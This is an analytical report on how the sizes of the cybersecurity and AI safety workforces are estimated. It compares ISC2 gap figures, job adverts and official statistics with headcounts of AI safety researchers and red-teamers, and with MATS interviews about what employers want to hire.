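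| Year | Gap (millions) | Workforce (millions) | Countries in workforce estimate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.93 | None | None | 1,452 |
| 2019 | 4.07 | 2.8 | 11 | 3,237 |
| 2020 | 3.12 | 3.5 | 14 | 3,790 |
| 2021 | 2.72 | 4.2 | 14 | 4,753 |
| 2022 | 3.43 | 4.7 | 14 | 11,779 |
| 2023 | 4.00 | 5.5 | 18 | Over 14,000 |
| 2024 | 4.76 | 5.5 | 18 | 15,852 |

About half of the rise in the estimated workforce between 2022 and 2023 comes from including four countries in Africa and the Middle East that the earlier estimate left out.

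Other changes in ISC2's estimates are harder to explain. ISC2 put Germany's cybersecurity workforce at 175,159 in 2020, and a later ISC2 account put it at 464,782 in 2021. Over the same year, its estimate for Britain fell from 365,823 to 300,087. Germany can't plausibly have gained 290,000 security workers in the first full year of the pandemic, so most of the increase must come from how the workforce was estimated. ISC2 (2021) nonetheless reported that 700,000 professionals had joined the workforce that year, and Germany's increase accounts for about two-fifths of that number. ISC2's *(ISC)2 Cybersecurity Workforce Study* (2022) reported that India's workforce gap grew by 630.9 percent in one year.

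The meaning of the gap also seems to have changed. The gap shrank in the 2020 downturn because, ISC2 explained, the estimate "depends directly on how businesses report investment in hiring", and businesses were planning to invest less. It fell again in 2021, which ISC2 linked to weak hiring plans among small and medium-sized firms in the Asia-Pacific region. By 2024, ISC2 was treating need as independent of whether employers had money to hire, and it reported a record gap despite budget cuts. The figures of 2.7 million and 4.8 million therefore measure different things, and the rise between them should not be read as a trend in demand.

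The survey answers changed much less than the headline number. The share of respondents who said their organisation was short of security staff was 63 percent in 2018, 65 percent in 2019, 64 percent in 2020, nearly 70 percent in 2022 and 67 percent in 2024. The number of people each organisation wanted could have changed while this share stayed steady. But the share shows no swings as large as those in the headline number, so the extrapolation probably caused much of them.

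### Why ISC2 stopped publishing a gap

ISC2's next study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), had a record 16,029 respondents but did not estimate the workforce gap. ISC2's explanation was that respondents in 2024 and 2025 had ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. That is a reasonable argument for measuring skills, but it doesn't explain why ISC2 stopped estimating the gap in 2025. It had published an estimate in 2024, when 64 percent of respondents already thought that skills gaps could do more harm than staff shortages.

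In 2025, 59 percent of respondents reported critical or significant skills needs on their teams, up from 44 percent a year earlier. This is evidence of a skills gap, meaning that existing staff lack some of the abilities their teams need, and training may close it without any hiring. Over the same period, the share who said they had the right number of security staff rose from 30 to 34 percent.

A third of respondents said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately. When ISC2 asked what caused skills shortages, 30 percent said they couldn't find people with the right skills, 29 percent said they couldn't afford to hire enough people, and 10 percent said they could find suitable people but couldn't afford them. One respondent in five had received no pay rise in the past year, and 57 percent had received a rise of between 1 and 9 percent. Employers bidding hard for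 scarce workers would probably have raised pay by more.

ISC2 (2025) announced these results under a headline about skill shortages surpassing headcount. ISC2 (2026) announced its next study in December 2026 under a headline about the uncertainty and opportunity AI creates for the workforce.

### What job adverts add

Job adverts record what employers did, so they avoid some of the problems with asking people what their organisation needs. CyberSeek, a US website backed by NIST, the trade association CompTIA and the data company Lightcast, compares the number of cybersecurity workers with the number of online job adverts. In June 2025 it reported about 514,000 adverts over the previous 12 months, and enough workers for 74 percent of the jobs employers wanted to fill.

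The ratio is easy to misread because nearly all of those workers already have jobs. If one of them takes an advertised post, they usually leave another one vacant. Ordinary turnover also produces adverts, even where there are plenty of candidates.

More recently, CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) found 235,786 US adverts for cybersecurity jobs in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4 percent fewer than the 320,210 in the same months of 2025. CyberSN is a staffing firm with no obvious reason to exaggerate a fall in hiring. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, points out that 2025 was an unusually strong year. The 2026 total was only about 4 percent below the 2024 total, though it was still the lowest in the four years CyberSN has tracked.

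The mix of jobs advertised also changed. Adverts for penetration testers fell by nearly half in a year. Those for AI security engineers more than tripled, but only to about 2,400. The share of adverts for governance, risk and compliance, which includes dealing with auditors and regulators, grew from 9.4 percent in 2023 to 14.8 percent in 2026. A single figure for cybersecurity jobs therefore does not show these large changes in opposite directions.

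Counting adverts can overstate the number of vacancies. A company may list a post on its own website while two recruiters list it elsewhere, and all three may renew the listing a month later, so one job produces six listings. An employer that would accept someone in any of five cities may post five adverts for one job. CyberSN removes duplicates, but they are hard for software to detect when a recruiter has rewritten the text and left out the employer's name.

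Removing duplicates still leaves adverts for jobs that nobody intends to fill. Some employers advertise to collect CVs for later, to look as if they are growing, or because a rule requires them to, even when they have already chosen an internal candidate. A contractor may advertise posts that will exist only if it wins a contract, and rival bidders may advertise the same posts. To detect these cases, an analyst would have to follow a sample of adverts and find out whether anyone started work. Adverts can also understate demand, because one advert may cover several hires and some employers recruit privately.

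Comparing a claim with advert counts can still show that it is implausible. Deccan Chronicle's *Cyber Talent Gap Widens as Hybrid Skill Demand Outpaces Supply* (2026) reports the consultancy Accenture's finding that 46 percent of cybersecurity positions are vacant. If that share applied to the United States, and ISC2's estimate of 1.3 million American workers were right, the country would have about 1.1 million vacant posts. CyberSN counted less than a quarter as many adverts in nine months. The companies Accenture studied may be unusual, or the 46 percent may include posts that employers want but have not tried to fill.

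### What government figures show

Official statistics use narrower definitions, and their totals are much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 182,800 information security analysts in the United States in 2024, about a seventh of ISC2's estimate of the country's cybersecurity workforce that year. Both figures could be right, because the official one leaves out many managers, network engineers and software developers who do security work, while ISC2 includes people who do it part-time. But ISC2's estimate of the US workforce gap, 504,307 people, is nearly three times the number of analysts the Bureau counted.

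The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics has tried to reconcile such figures. Its *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) says that most earlier estimates came from private companies and administrative data providers, which used a mix of methods and definitions. The report considers both job titles and the work people do, and gives lower and upper bounds for the size of the workforce. This range shows how much the estimate depends on the definition.

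Official pay data allow a version of Blank and Stigler's test, which is whether pay in an occupation is rising faster than in others. Median pay for American information security analysts rose 27 percent, from $98,350 in May 2018 to $124,910 in May 2024. Over the same period, the median rose 23 percent for computing occupations and 28 percent for all workers. Security analysts' pay therefore rose slightly faster than pay in computing, but not faster than pay across the whole workforce.

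This is weak evidence of a growing shortage, but it doesn't rule one out. The occupation grew by more than 60 percent in those years. If many of the new analysts were junior, they would have held the median down even while employers competed hard for experienced staff. Pay had also risen unusually fast in low-wage jobs after the pandemic, which made it harder for analysts' pay to outpace that of all workers.

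The British government surveys businesses in general, as well as security firms, about cyber skills every year. It estimated a shortfall of 11,200 people for 2023, down from 14,100 the year before, and attributed the fall mainly to slower growth in the sector. ISC2's gap for Britain that year was 73,439. The government estimated how far the year's new recruits fell short of the year's demand, whereas ISC2 based its figure on everyone employers would ideally have.

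The same British survey found that about half of businesses had a gap in basic skills, meaning that the person in charge of cybersecurity lacked confidence in tasks such as setting up a firewall or storing personal data safely. Much of that gap is in small firms that don't need a full-time specialist. They could close it with a short course or an outside contractor, so it would be a mistake to convert the gap into a number of missing professionals.

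### Is the shortage real?

Sceptics have long argued that the market will solve most of the problem. Libicki, Senty and Pollak made this case in *Hackers Wanted*, a 2014 study for the research organisation RAND. They accepted that demand had outrun supply since about 2007, but expected higher pay and more education to draw people in. They argued that drastic measures to train more people would take five to ten years to produce results, and might then leave the country with too many narrowly trained people. They thought the scarcity was most serious among the very best specialists, whom mass training doesn't produce.

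Entrants who can't find work are the sceptics' most visible evidence. ISC2 surveys people responsible for cybersecurity at a workplace, so it largely misses these entrants. Even among those with jobs, 28 percent told ISC2 in 2025 that they had considered switching careers because of the state of the cybersecurity job market, and 16 percent said they regretted entering the field.

Employers also offer few openings to beginners. In the 2024 study, 31 percent of respondents said their teams had no entry-level staff, and 15 percent said their teams had nobody with one to three years of experience. Hiring managers with open posts were mostly seeking mid-level and senior staff. In adverts for junior jobs, some employers ask for the CISSP, ISC2's best-known certificate, which normally requires five years of relevant work.

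ISC2's own 2022 analysis gives sceptics some support. Among respondents whose teams were short of staff, 43 percent blamed a lack of qualified people, making it the most common explanation. ISC2 then ranked the explanations by the share of people giving each one who described their shortage as significant rather than slight. Inability to find talent ranked last, while failing to prioritise security, train staff or offer promotion ranked highest. This is only a correlation, and staff in badly understaffed teams may be readier to blame their managers, but one would not expect this ranking if a lack of candidates were the main cause.

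ISC2, ISACA, CompTIA and SANS all publish surveys or data about the cybersecurity workforce, and all sell certificates. A shortage of people encourages newcomers to buy a first certificate, and a shortage of skills encourages existing staff to buy another. This is a reason to check their methods, but not to dismiss everything they publish. ISC2 reported that a lack of budget had overtaken a lack of talent as the top cause of shortages in 2024, which does little to help it sell certificates. ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026) also reports shrinking budgets alongside overstretched teams.

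Those who believe in the shortage can reply that employers still lack experienced specialists. A quarter of ISC2's 2025 respondents said that skills shortages had forced their organisations to put underqualified or inexperienced people into roles. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Insights on Entry-Level Cyber Workforce Preparedness* reports that employers generally think well of their entry-level hires but struggle to find the right mix of knowledge, experience and communication skills. SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), with 947 respondents, has one chapter on the dominance of senior hiring and another on a widening skills gap.

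Surveys can also suggest that the shortage does harm. In the 2024 study, 22 percent of respondents at organisations with critical or significant skills gaps reported a material breach in the past year, compared with 17 percent of all those willing to answer. But a breach can also reveal that a team lacks skills, which may explain part of the link.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. RAND's forecast that scarcity would persist mainly at the top of the profession fits a market where employers can't find senior engineers while graduates are unemployed and budgets are flat. The forecast conflicts only with the idea that 4.8 million vacancies are open to anyone with a certificate. Employers are partly causing the senior shortage themselves, since a team that hires no beginners this year will have fewer experienced people in five years for it to promote or for other employers to hire.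 The fall in adverts for penetration testers suggests that the shortage is also more severe in some specialisms than in others.

### Measuring a younger field

AI safety has few enough employers that a researcher could contact nearly all of them. This would avoid ISC2's riskiest step, multiplying answers from a sample by business counts and American ratios. An employer's funded vacancies, the posts it would create if a donor paid for them, and the number of people it believes should work on the problem could easily differ by a factor of ten. A survey that asks only how many staff the organisation "needs" will get answers that mix all three. The question should specify which one it means, along with a salary and a level of experience.

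The researcher should also talk to people outside the field, such as rejected applicants, who can describe how many jobs they applied for, how far they got and what they did instead. The employers' answers will contain none of this. If several employers report a shortage but all rejected the same person for lack of experience, training more beginners is unlikely to help.

Definitions will have to change as the work does. When they do, researchers can calculate one year's figures under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can see how much of any rise comes from the change. ISC2 could have avoided much confusion by doing this for Germany in 2021. In a field of about a thousand people, including machine-learning engineers who spend a quarter of their time on safety might double the measured workforce.

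## Counts of people working on AI safety and red-teaming

The figure of about a thousand people in AI safety comes mostly from one spreadsheet, which Stephen McAleese compiled for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). His total was 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same. About 600 were in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, mainly policy, governance and advocacy.

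McAleese found organisations by searching the web, visiting their sites and using data from MATS, the fellowship programme. He recorded each organisation's founding year, type of work and number of FTEs. He estimated the FTEs by looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent research, then making what he called an "intuitive guess". An early version listed Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. A reader noticed the duplicate, and the corrected list has one entry with 30 FTEs.

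The corrected technical list has 67 active organisations and 604 FTEs. AISI is the largest with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. These five make up 30 percent of the total, so a bad estimate for one of them could matter more than missing several small groups. University groups account for about 130 FTEs. Each organisation is listed under only one category, so readers can't tell how many people work on each problem. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

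### How fast the field is growing

In 2022 McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Over the next three years the technical figure rose to 604, or 26 percent a year. The non-technical figure rose fivefold to 500, or 71 percent a year, which hiring alone is unlikely to explain. Some of the rise comes from new institutions, such as the European AI Office, which was founded in 2024 and is listed with 50 FTEs. But organisations founded before 2022 account for about 250 of the 500. Either they more than doubled in size or the earlier count left many of them out, and McAleese said he included more organisations the second time.

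His published growth rates come from fitted curves instead. For the technical data from 2010 to 2025, he used an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage every year, and got 24 percent a year for organisations and 21 percent for FTEs. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, and he described it as growth of about 30 percent a year. Because a straight line adds the same number of people each year, its percentage growth falls as the field gets bigger, so 30 percent can only be a rough average.

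The technical rate of 21 percent a year has a worse problem. McAleese had no staff numbers for past years, so he gave each organisation its 2025 staff for every year since its founding, including 30 safety FTEs for Google DeepMind in 2010. An organisation that went from 2 people in 2020 to 40 in 2025 would have grown by 82 percent a year, but the model would show no growth. The 21 percent therefore mostly measures how fast people founded organisations. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people working on catastrophic risks from AI. The model gave about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high. If the early figures are too high, the field has grown faster than 21 percent a year.

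Another reader estimated that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, and inferred that safety research was falling behind. That may be true, but the error in the 21 percent figure could be large enough to explain the whole difference.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Increasing the technical total by 21 percent gives about 730, but this is an extrapolation from an unreliable curve.

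### People the list misses

*Loss of control*, a page by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says 1,100 may be an undercount because the figure covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It would probably leave out a professor in an ordinary computer science department who studies how to make language models more honest. China is also thinly covered. The technical list has one Chinese group, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

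Some entries are probably too high. McAleese listed 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Someone who worked there commented that the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of the staff worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

The counts are most uncertain for AI companies. The list gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta only 90 technical FTEs between them, with 15 at OpenAI. Readers were surprised, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety and had judged their size partly from published research. Companies don't publish all their research, so this method tends to undercount. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams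 at Anthropic alone. If the 40 people McAleese counted there were split among those teams, each would have about three. A few of the teams, such as trust and safety, do work he wouldn't have counted, but 40 still seems too low.

Arb Research also estimated safety staff as a share of all employees at five large AI companies. The estimates ranged from below 1 percent to below 5 percent, depending on the company. These are upper limits, so they don't give a total. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a rough tally in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She wrote that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean perhaps 250 to 400 people. Her tally came to about 3.4 percent of the companies' staff. It combines teams of very different sizes, since xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff and OpenAI about 200.

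OpenAI's safety staff could therefore number 15 or 200. Differing definitions probably explain much of this gap. An employee who bans abusive accounts works on safety but does no alignment research, so a count of alignment researchers should exclude that person. If 350 people at the companies did qualify, McAleese's technical total would rise from 604 to about 860.

One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese put the technical field of 2016 at fewer than 50 people, and in 2025 he put it at more than 100. The reader argued that if he keeps discovering people who had been there for years, the true current total is probably 50 to 100 percent higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese pointed out that organisations grew from one person in the earlier model but have their full staff from the start in the new one, which alone raises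 the figures for past years. So the revisions can't show how many people are missing from the current count, though an undercount of that size is plausible for the other reasons.

### Earlier and wider estimates

The best-documented older count is in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours. Hilton estimated that 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were working directly on reducing risks from AI that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, with a 90 percent chance that the true number lay between 200 and 1,000. He left out people still training for this work, and research that addresses other harms from AI but might indirectly reduce existential risk.

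He made three estimates and combined them. The first used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and gave 196 technical FTEs. The second adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science, and gave 580. The third adapted McAleese's 2022 count and gave 267. Hilton took the geometric mean, which for three numbers means multiplying them and taking the cube root:

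(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

The same calculation for governance and strategy, with estimates of 151, 100 and 81, gives about 107. Adding this to the technical figure gives 419, which he rounded to 400. A geometric mean reduces the effect of one very high estimate. The ordinary average for technical work would have been 348.

The second estimate ranged from 125 to 1,848 technical FTEs, mostly because it was unclear how much academic research to include. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post by technicalities, had argued that academics in neighbouring areas contributed at least as much, to an order of magnitude, as the groups funded by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. The author was highly confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in any particular number, which still seems about right.

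Hilton also estimated that some 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff at the same organisations. His range was 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is close to a guess. 80,000 Hours reported that the whole exercise took about two days, and that a rougher version had taken three or four hours and given 300. Hilton didn't think more work would narrow the range enough to change anyone's decisions. That may be true for choosing a career, but not for judging whether employers are short of 50 people or 500.

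80,000 Hours estimated in 2026 that "a few thousand people" were working on major AI risks, and added that not all of them focused on AI systems seeking power. It didn't publish a list or calculation to support this number. The comparison below shows how much the total depends on who is included.

| Who counts | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI | 400 | Hilton, 2023 |
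| The same, plus complementary roles | 1,200 | Hilton, 2023 |
| Technical FTEs at listed AI safety organisations | 604 | McAleese, 2025 |
| The same, plus policy, governance and advocacy | 1,100 | McAleese, 2025 |
| FTEs adjusting models' behaviour at most AI companies | Over 500 | Arb Research, 2025 |
| Anyone working on major AI risks | A few thousand | 80,000 Hours, 2026 |

Arb Research estimates that over 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model until its output is closer to what people want. This work also makes the model a better product. Arb Research qualifies the number with "in some sense", and few of these people can be among McAleese's 90 company FTEs. Including all of them would nearly double the count of the technical field.

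Part-timers cause a similar problem. Suppose 2,000 academics each spend a tenth of their time on AI safety. They would add 200 FTEs to McAleese's 1,100, an increase of 18 percent. If each academic were counted as one person instead, the total would rise from 1,100 to 3,100. "A few thousand people" and "1,100 FTEs" could therefore both be correct.

### Counting papers and authors

Publications are public, so counting them may avoid the guesswork of counting people from staff pages. Arb Research describes in *Methodology*, on the website for its review, how it collected a year of work up to November 2025. The team searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", added every paper by about 120 known safety researchers, and went through specialist forums, collecting about 3,300 candidate links. It first sorted the links with software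 and language models, but both missed things, and the team ended up going through the pre-filtered links by hand.

The final review had about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. *Methodology* attributes the longer list to both a more thorough search and growth in the field, which it puts at around 20 percent. If that estimate is roughly right, the more thorough search accounts for most of the increase of more than 160 percent in links since 2024.

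Search terms are another source of error. A search for "alignment" returns papers on aligning sequences and misses relevant work by some academics who write about "steerability" and never mention alignment. The review also leaves out misuse and general tests of what models can do, so it would miss much of AI red-teaming even if every red-teamer published their work.

Arb Research counted links, not authors, and converting one count into the other is hard. An author count would include everyone on a large company's paper, which may have 40 authors, some of whom spent only a week on it. It would also include a student who published one safety paper and then left for finance. But it would miss someone who spends all year testing unreleased models and publishes nothing.

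For governance, McAleese used a simpler measure, counting researchers who had tagged their Google Scholar profiles with "AI governance". He found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. The interest is clearly real, but researchers choose their own tags, and a law professor can add one without changing what they work on. The number of people working on governance may therefore have grown more slowly than the number of tags, which rose nearly sevenfold.

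### Estimating the people nobody has listed

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see what share of it has marks. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of names. Let N be the unknown size of the field, n1 and n2 the lengths of the lists, and m the number of names on both. If the second list is a fair sample of the field, the share of it that also appears on the first list should match the first list's share of the whole field:

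m / n2 = n1 / N, and so N = n1 · n2 / m

In an invented example, one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 200 names are on both. The first list contains 40 percent of the people on the second, so it should contain about 40 percent of the field, which puts the field at about 1,500 people. The two lists together name 900 people, so about 600 would be on neither.

Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists only works if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other, and in AI safety it almost certainly does. Someone who has been through MATS, works in Berkeley and posts on the usual forums will turn up on any list that people in the field put together, while a researcher at a university in Seoul might not be on any. McAleese got some of his data from MATS itself.

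Suppose the field actually has 1,500 people, of whom 500 are insiders and 1,000 are outsiders. The first list includes 80 percent of insiders and 20 percent of outsiders, for a total of 600 names. The second includes 70 percent of insiders and 15 percent of outsiders, for a total of 500. If the lists are otherwise unrelated, they share 280 insiders and 30 outsiders, or 310 names. The formula gives 600 × 500 / 310, or about 970 people, which leaves out more than a third of the field.

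Applying the formula to each group separately corrects the estimate in this example. It gives 400 × 350 / 280 = 500 for insiders and 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000 for outsiders. In practice nobody knows who is an insider, though a researcher could split the names by country, or by whether they work in universities, companies or non-profits. A third list would help show which lists share suspiciously many names. However many lists are used, the method can't count company staff who never publish and aren't on any public page.

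The estimate can also be too high. If one list comes from American non-profits and the other from Chinese universities, they will share very few names, and the formula will greatly overestimate the size of the field. If the researcher fails to match 40 of the 200 shared names because people use initials or have changed their surnames, the estimate rises from 1,500 to 1,875. It also rises if people leave the field between the two lists.

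Nobody appears to have used capture-recapture on AI safety. McAleese's spreadsheet wouldn't be enough, because it gives a headcount for each organisation and the method requires names. A capture-recapture study would be fairly cheap, and the overlap between lists would be interesting even if the estimated total was too low.

### No sound count of AI red-teamers

There is no sound count of AI red-teamers. Arb Research lists company teams that probably do such work, including Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and OpenAI's Preparedness team, but doesn't give their sizes. McAleese's list has 100 FTEs at three organisations that mainly evaluate models (AISI, METR and Apollo Research) and 21 at five small AI security organisations. The total of 121 is not a reliable count of red-teamers, because many evaluators measure what a model can do without trying to break its safeguards, and because it leaves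 out every red-teamer inside an AI company.

Outside testers are even harder to count. One company may pay a virologist for 15 hours to probe a model, and another may pay the same virologist a month later. Adding up the two companies' testers would count this person twice, and neither company would employ the virologist as a red-teamer in the ordinary sense.

Job titles don't reliably identify people who work on AI safety or red-teaming, because "red team" is usually a cybersecurity term, and people who test chatbots may have titles such as "research scientist" or "policy analyst". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also warns that job adverts show the roles a company wants to fill, not its current staff. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or brand new. CyberSN's count of adverts for AI security engineers has both problems, and many of those engineers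 would defend AI systems rather than test them for weaknesses.

Public contests that offer prizes for getting a model to break its rules can attract far more people than any company employs for this work, but entrants shouldn't be counted as full-time workers. If 2,000 people each spend ten hours on a contest, their 20,000 hours equal about a year's work for 11 full-time staff, and many will try the same few tricks. A contest can still find serious weaknesses, and an organiser could use it to spot talented people, but the number of entrants is a very poor guide to how many could do the job for a living or would want to.

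A researcher could choose a definition of red-teaming, then ask companies, evaluators and contractors how many hours of it they paid for in a year. Collecting names or anonymous identifiers would help avoid double-counting people who work for several of them. Companies may be reluctant to answer, since a small number would make them look bad.

### The ratio to cybersecurity

Dividing ISC2's estimate of 5.5 million cybersecurity workers by McAleese's 1,100 AI safety FTEs gives a ratio of 5,000 to 1. Using only the 604 technical FTEs raises it to about 9,100 to 1, and taking "a few thousand" to mean 3,000 lowers it to about 1,800 to 1. The counting methods also differ, since ISC2 counted many part-timers as whole workers, while McAleese counted FTEs. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "thousands to one". Nobody can calculate a ratio for red-teamers and penetration testers, the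 most similar pair of jobs.

Some of the difference in size is to be expected. Nearly every organisation with computers needs someone to look after their security, and one company's firewall does not protect other companies. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and they may all be able to use a better training method found by one team.

The 5,000-to-1 ratio doesn't show which field has the worse shortage, because it leaves out how many people employers are trying to hire. If employers could fund 5.6 million cybersecurity jobs and 1,100 AI safety jobs at current pay, cybersecurity would be short of 100,000 people and AI safety would have no shortage. If they could instead fund 1,300 AI safety jobs, with both workforces unchanged, AI safety would be short of 200 people, or 18 percent of its workforce, compared with 2 percent in cybersecurity.

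People in AI safety more often use headcounts to argue that the field is neglected. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* notes that the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000. It infers that each additional person working on AI risks can make a bigger difference. This argument is a claim about social demand, meaning how many posts there ought to be.

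How small the field looks also depends on the comparison. One of McAleese's readers compared it with the 690,900 green jobs in Britain, and another objected that those aren't research jobs. McAleese's own examples included the Apollo programme, which involved about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which one person discovered. He thought the Human Genome Project, with around 3,000 researchers, was a closer match, and took it as a sign that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

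## Interviews, vacancies and pay in AI safety

Most evidence on hiring in AI safety comes from interviews with a few dozen employers, a handful of job adverts, and applicants' experiences.

### What employers told MATS

The MATS fellowship programme has twice interviewed employers to find out what kinds of people they need. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted them all, analysed the answers and wrote the report. Most interviewees led a team or programme, or had founded an organisation. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations they came from, which were AI companies, other safety organisations, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Fewer interviewees worked on governance than on technical research.

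The main finding was that the field has many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own problems and be useful straight away.

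The shortage of supervision also makes employers cautious, because a bad hire uses up supervision that someone better could have had. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. Ordinary academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

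By contrast, some large employers had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them. If a safety team could manage 30 people but the company allows it only 20 posts, ten more excellent applicants would not let the team grow beyond 20.

AI companies also divide technical safety work into research and implementation. Someone in implementation might, for example, make a product refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research reports that people can't learn this work outside the companies, which mostly fill these posts with their own engineers. More fellowships would therefore do little to relieve a shortage of implementation staff.

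MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. Because the interviewees are anonymous, readers can't tell whether a complaint about supervision came from a team of five or of 500. Managers may also prefer to blame a lack of senior people rather than their own slow recruitment. MATS trains junior researchers and uses the report to ask for donations, so it benefits from the conclusion that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring. Its conclusion that junior researchers are already plentiful is somewhat more credible because it goes against those interests.

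### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS had held 31 similar interviews in early 2024, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. It used them to sort researchers into three types, while accepting that few people fit any of them exactly:

- Connectors develop new research directions, linking theory to experiments.
- Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing direction and use each result to choose the next experiment.
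- Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part in it, but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

What employers wanted in 2024 depended on their size.

| Employer or funder in 2024 | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
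| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

A small organisation has usually formed around one Connector's idea and has little need for a second Connector. At around 20 people, the founders can no longer manage everyone, so they look for Amplifiers. Many interviewees said something like "50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors", or five Iterators per Amplifier.

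One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Connectors are the people most likely to start new organisations, and interviews with existing employers leave out the organisations they might start. The low demand for Connectors in 2024 is therefore poor evidence that the field had enough of them.

By late 2025 most employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations in the second study now expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experiments. Employers also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in governance.

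AI coding tools are one reason for the change. Interviewees said that senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and have to rewrite it later. If that is right, automation reduces the need for junior engineers, who are plentiful in the field, and increases the need for senior engineers, who are scarce. As in cybersecurity, fewer junior jobs now could also mean fewer senior people later.

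These forecasts are untested. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't expressly checked, though the three types still seemed sound. American employers in the early 1950s greatly overestimated how many engineers they would hire within a year, so forecasts two to five years ahead deserve some suspicion. The two studies also drew on interviews with different groups, and only the second covered governance in any depth, so part of the apparent shift may reflect who was in the sample.

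### How supervision limits growth

An invented example shows how much the supervision limit could matter. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, and each trains two juniors over three years. At the end, 80 percent of the juniors stay and become senior themselves, and none of the original seniors has left. The field then has

100 × (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 260 seniors

so the number of seniors has multiplied by 2.6 in three years. If j is the number of juniors per senior, r the share who stay, and T the years of training, the yearly growth rate is

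(1 + j·r)^(1/T) − 1

which here comes to about 37.5 percent. It is sensitive to all three numbers.

| Case | Seniors multiply by | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.6 in three years | 37.5% |
| Each senior trains only one junior | 1.8 in three years | 22% |
| Only half of juniors stay | 2.0 in three years | 26% |
| Training takes five years | 2.6 in five years | 21% |
| Each senior trains four juniors | 4.2 in three years | 61% |

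Nobody has measured these numbers for AI safety. McAleese's counts suggest that the technical workforce doubled between 2022 and 2025, which is 26 percent a year. If the number of seniors grew at the same pace, either supervision did not limit the field's growth in those years, or the real values were worse than in the starting case. Many combinations of values would produce 26 percent growth, including the row in which half of juniors stay.

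MATS reports that 80 percent of the people who took part in its programme before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. This measures something different from the 80 percent in the example, because someone can work in the field for years without becoming able to direct others' research.

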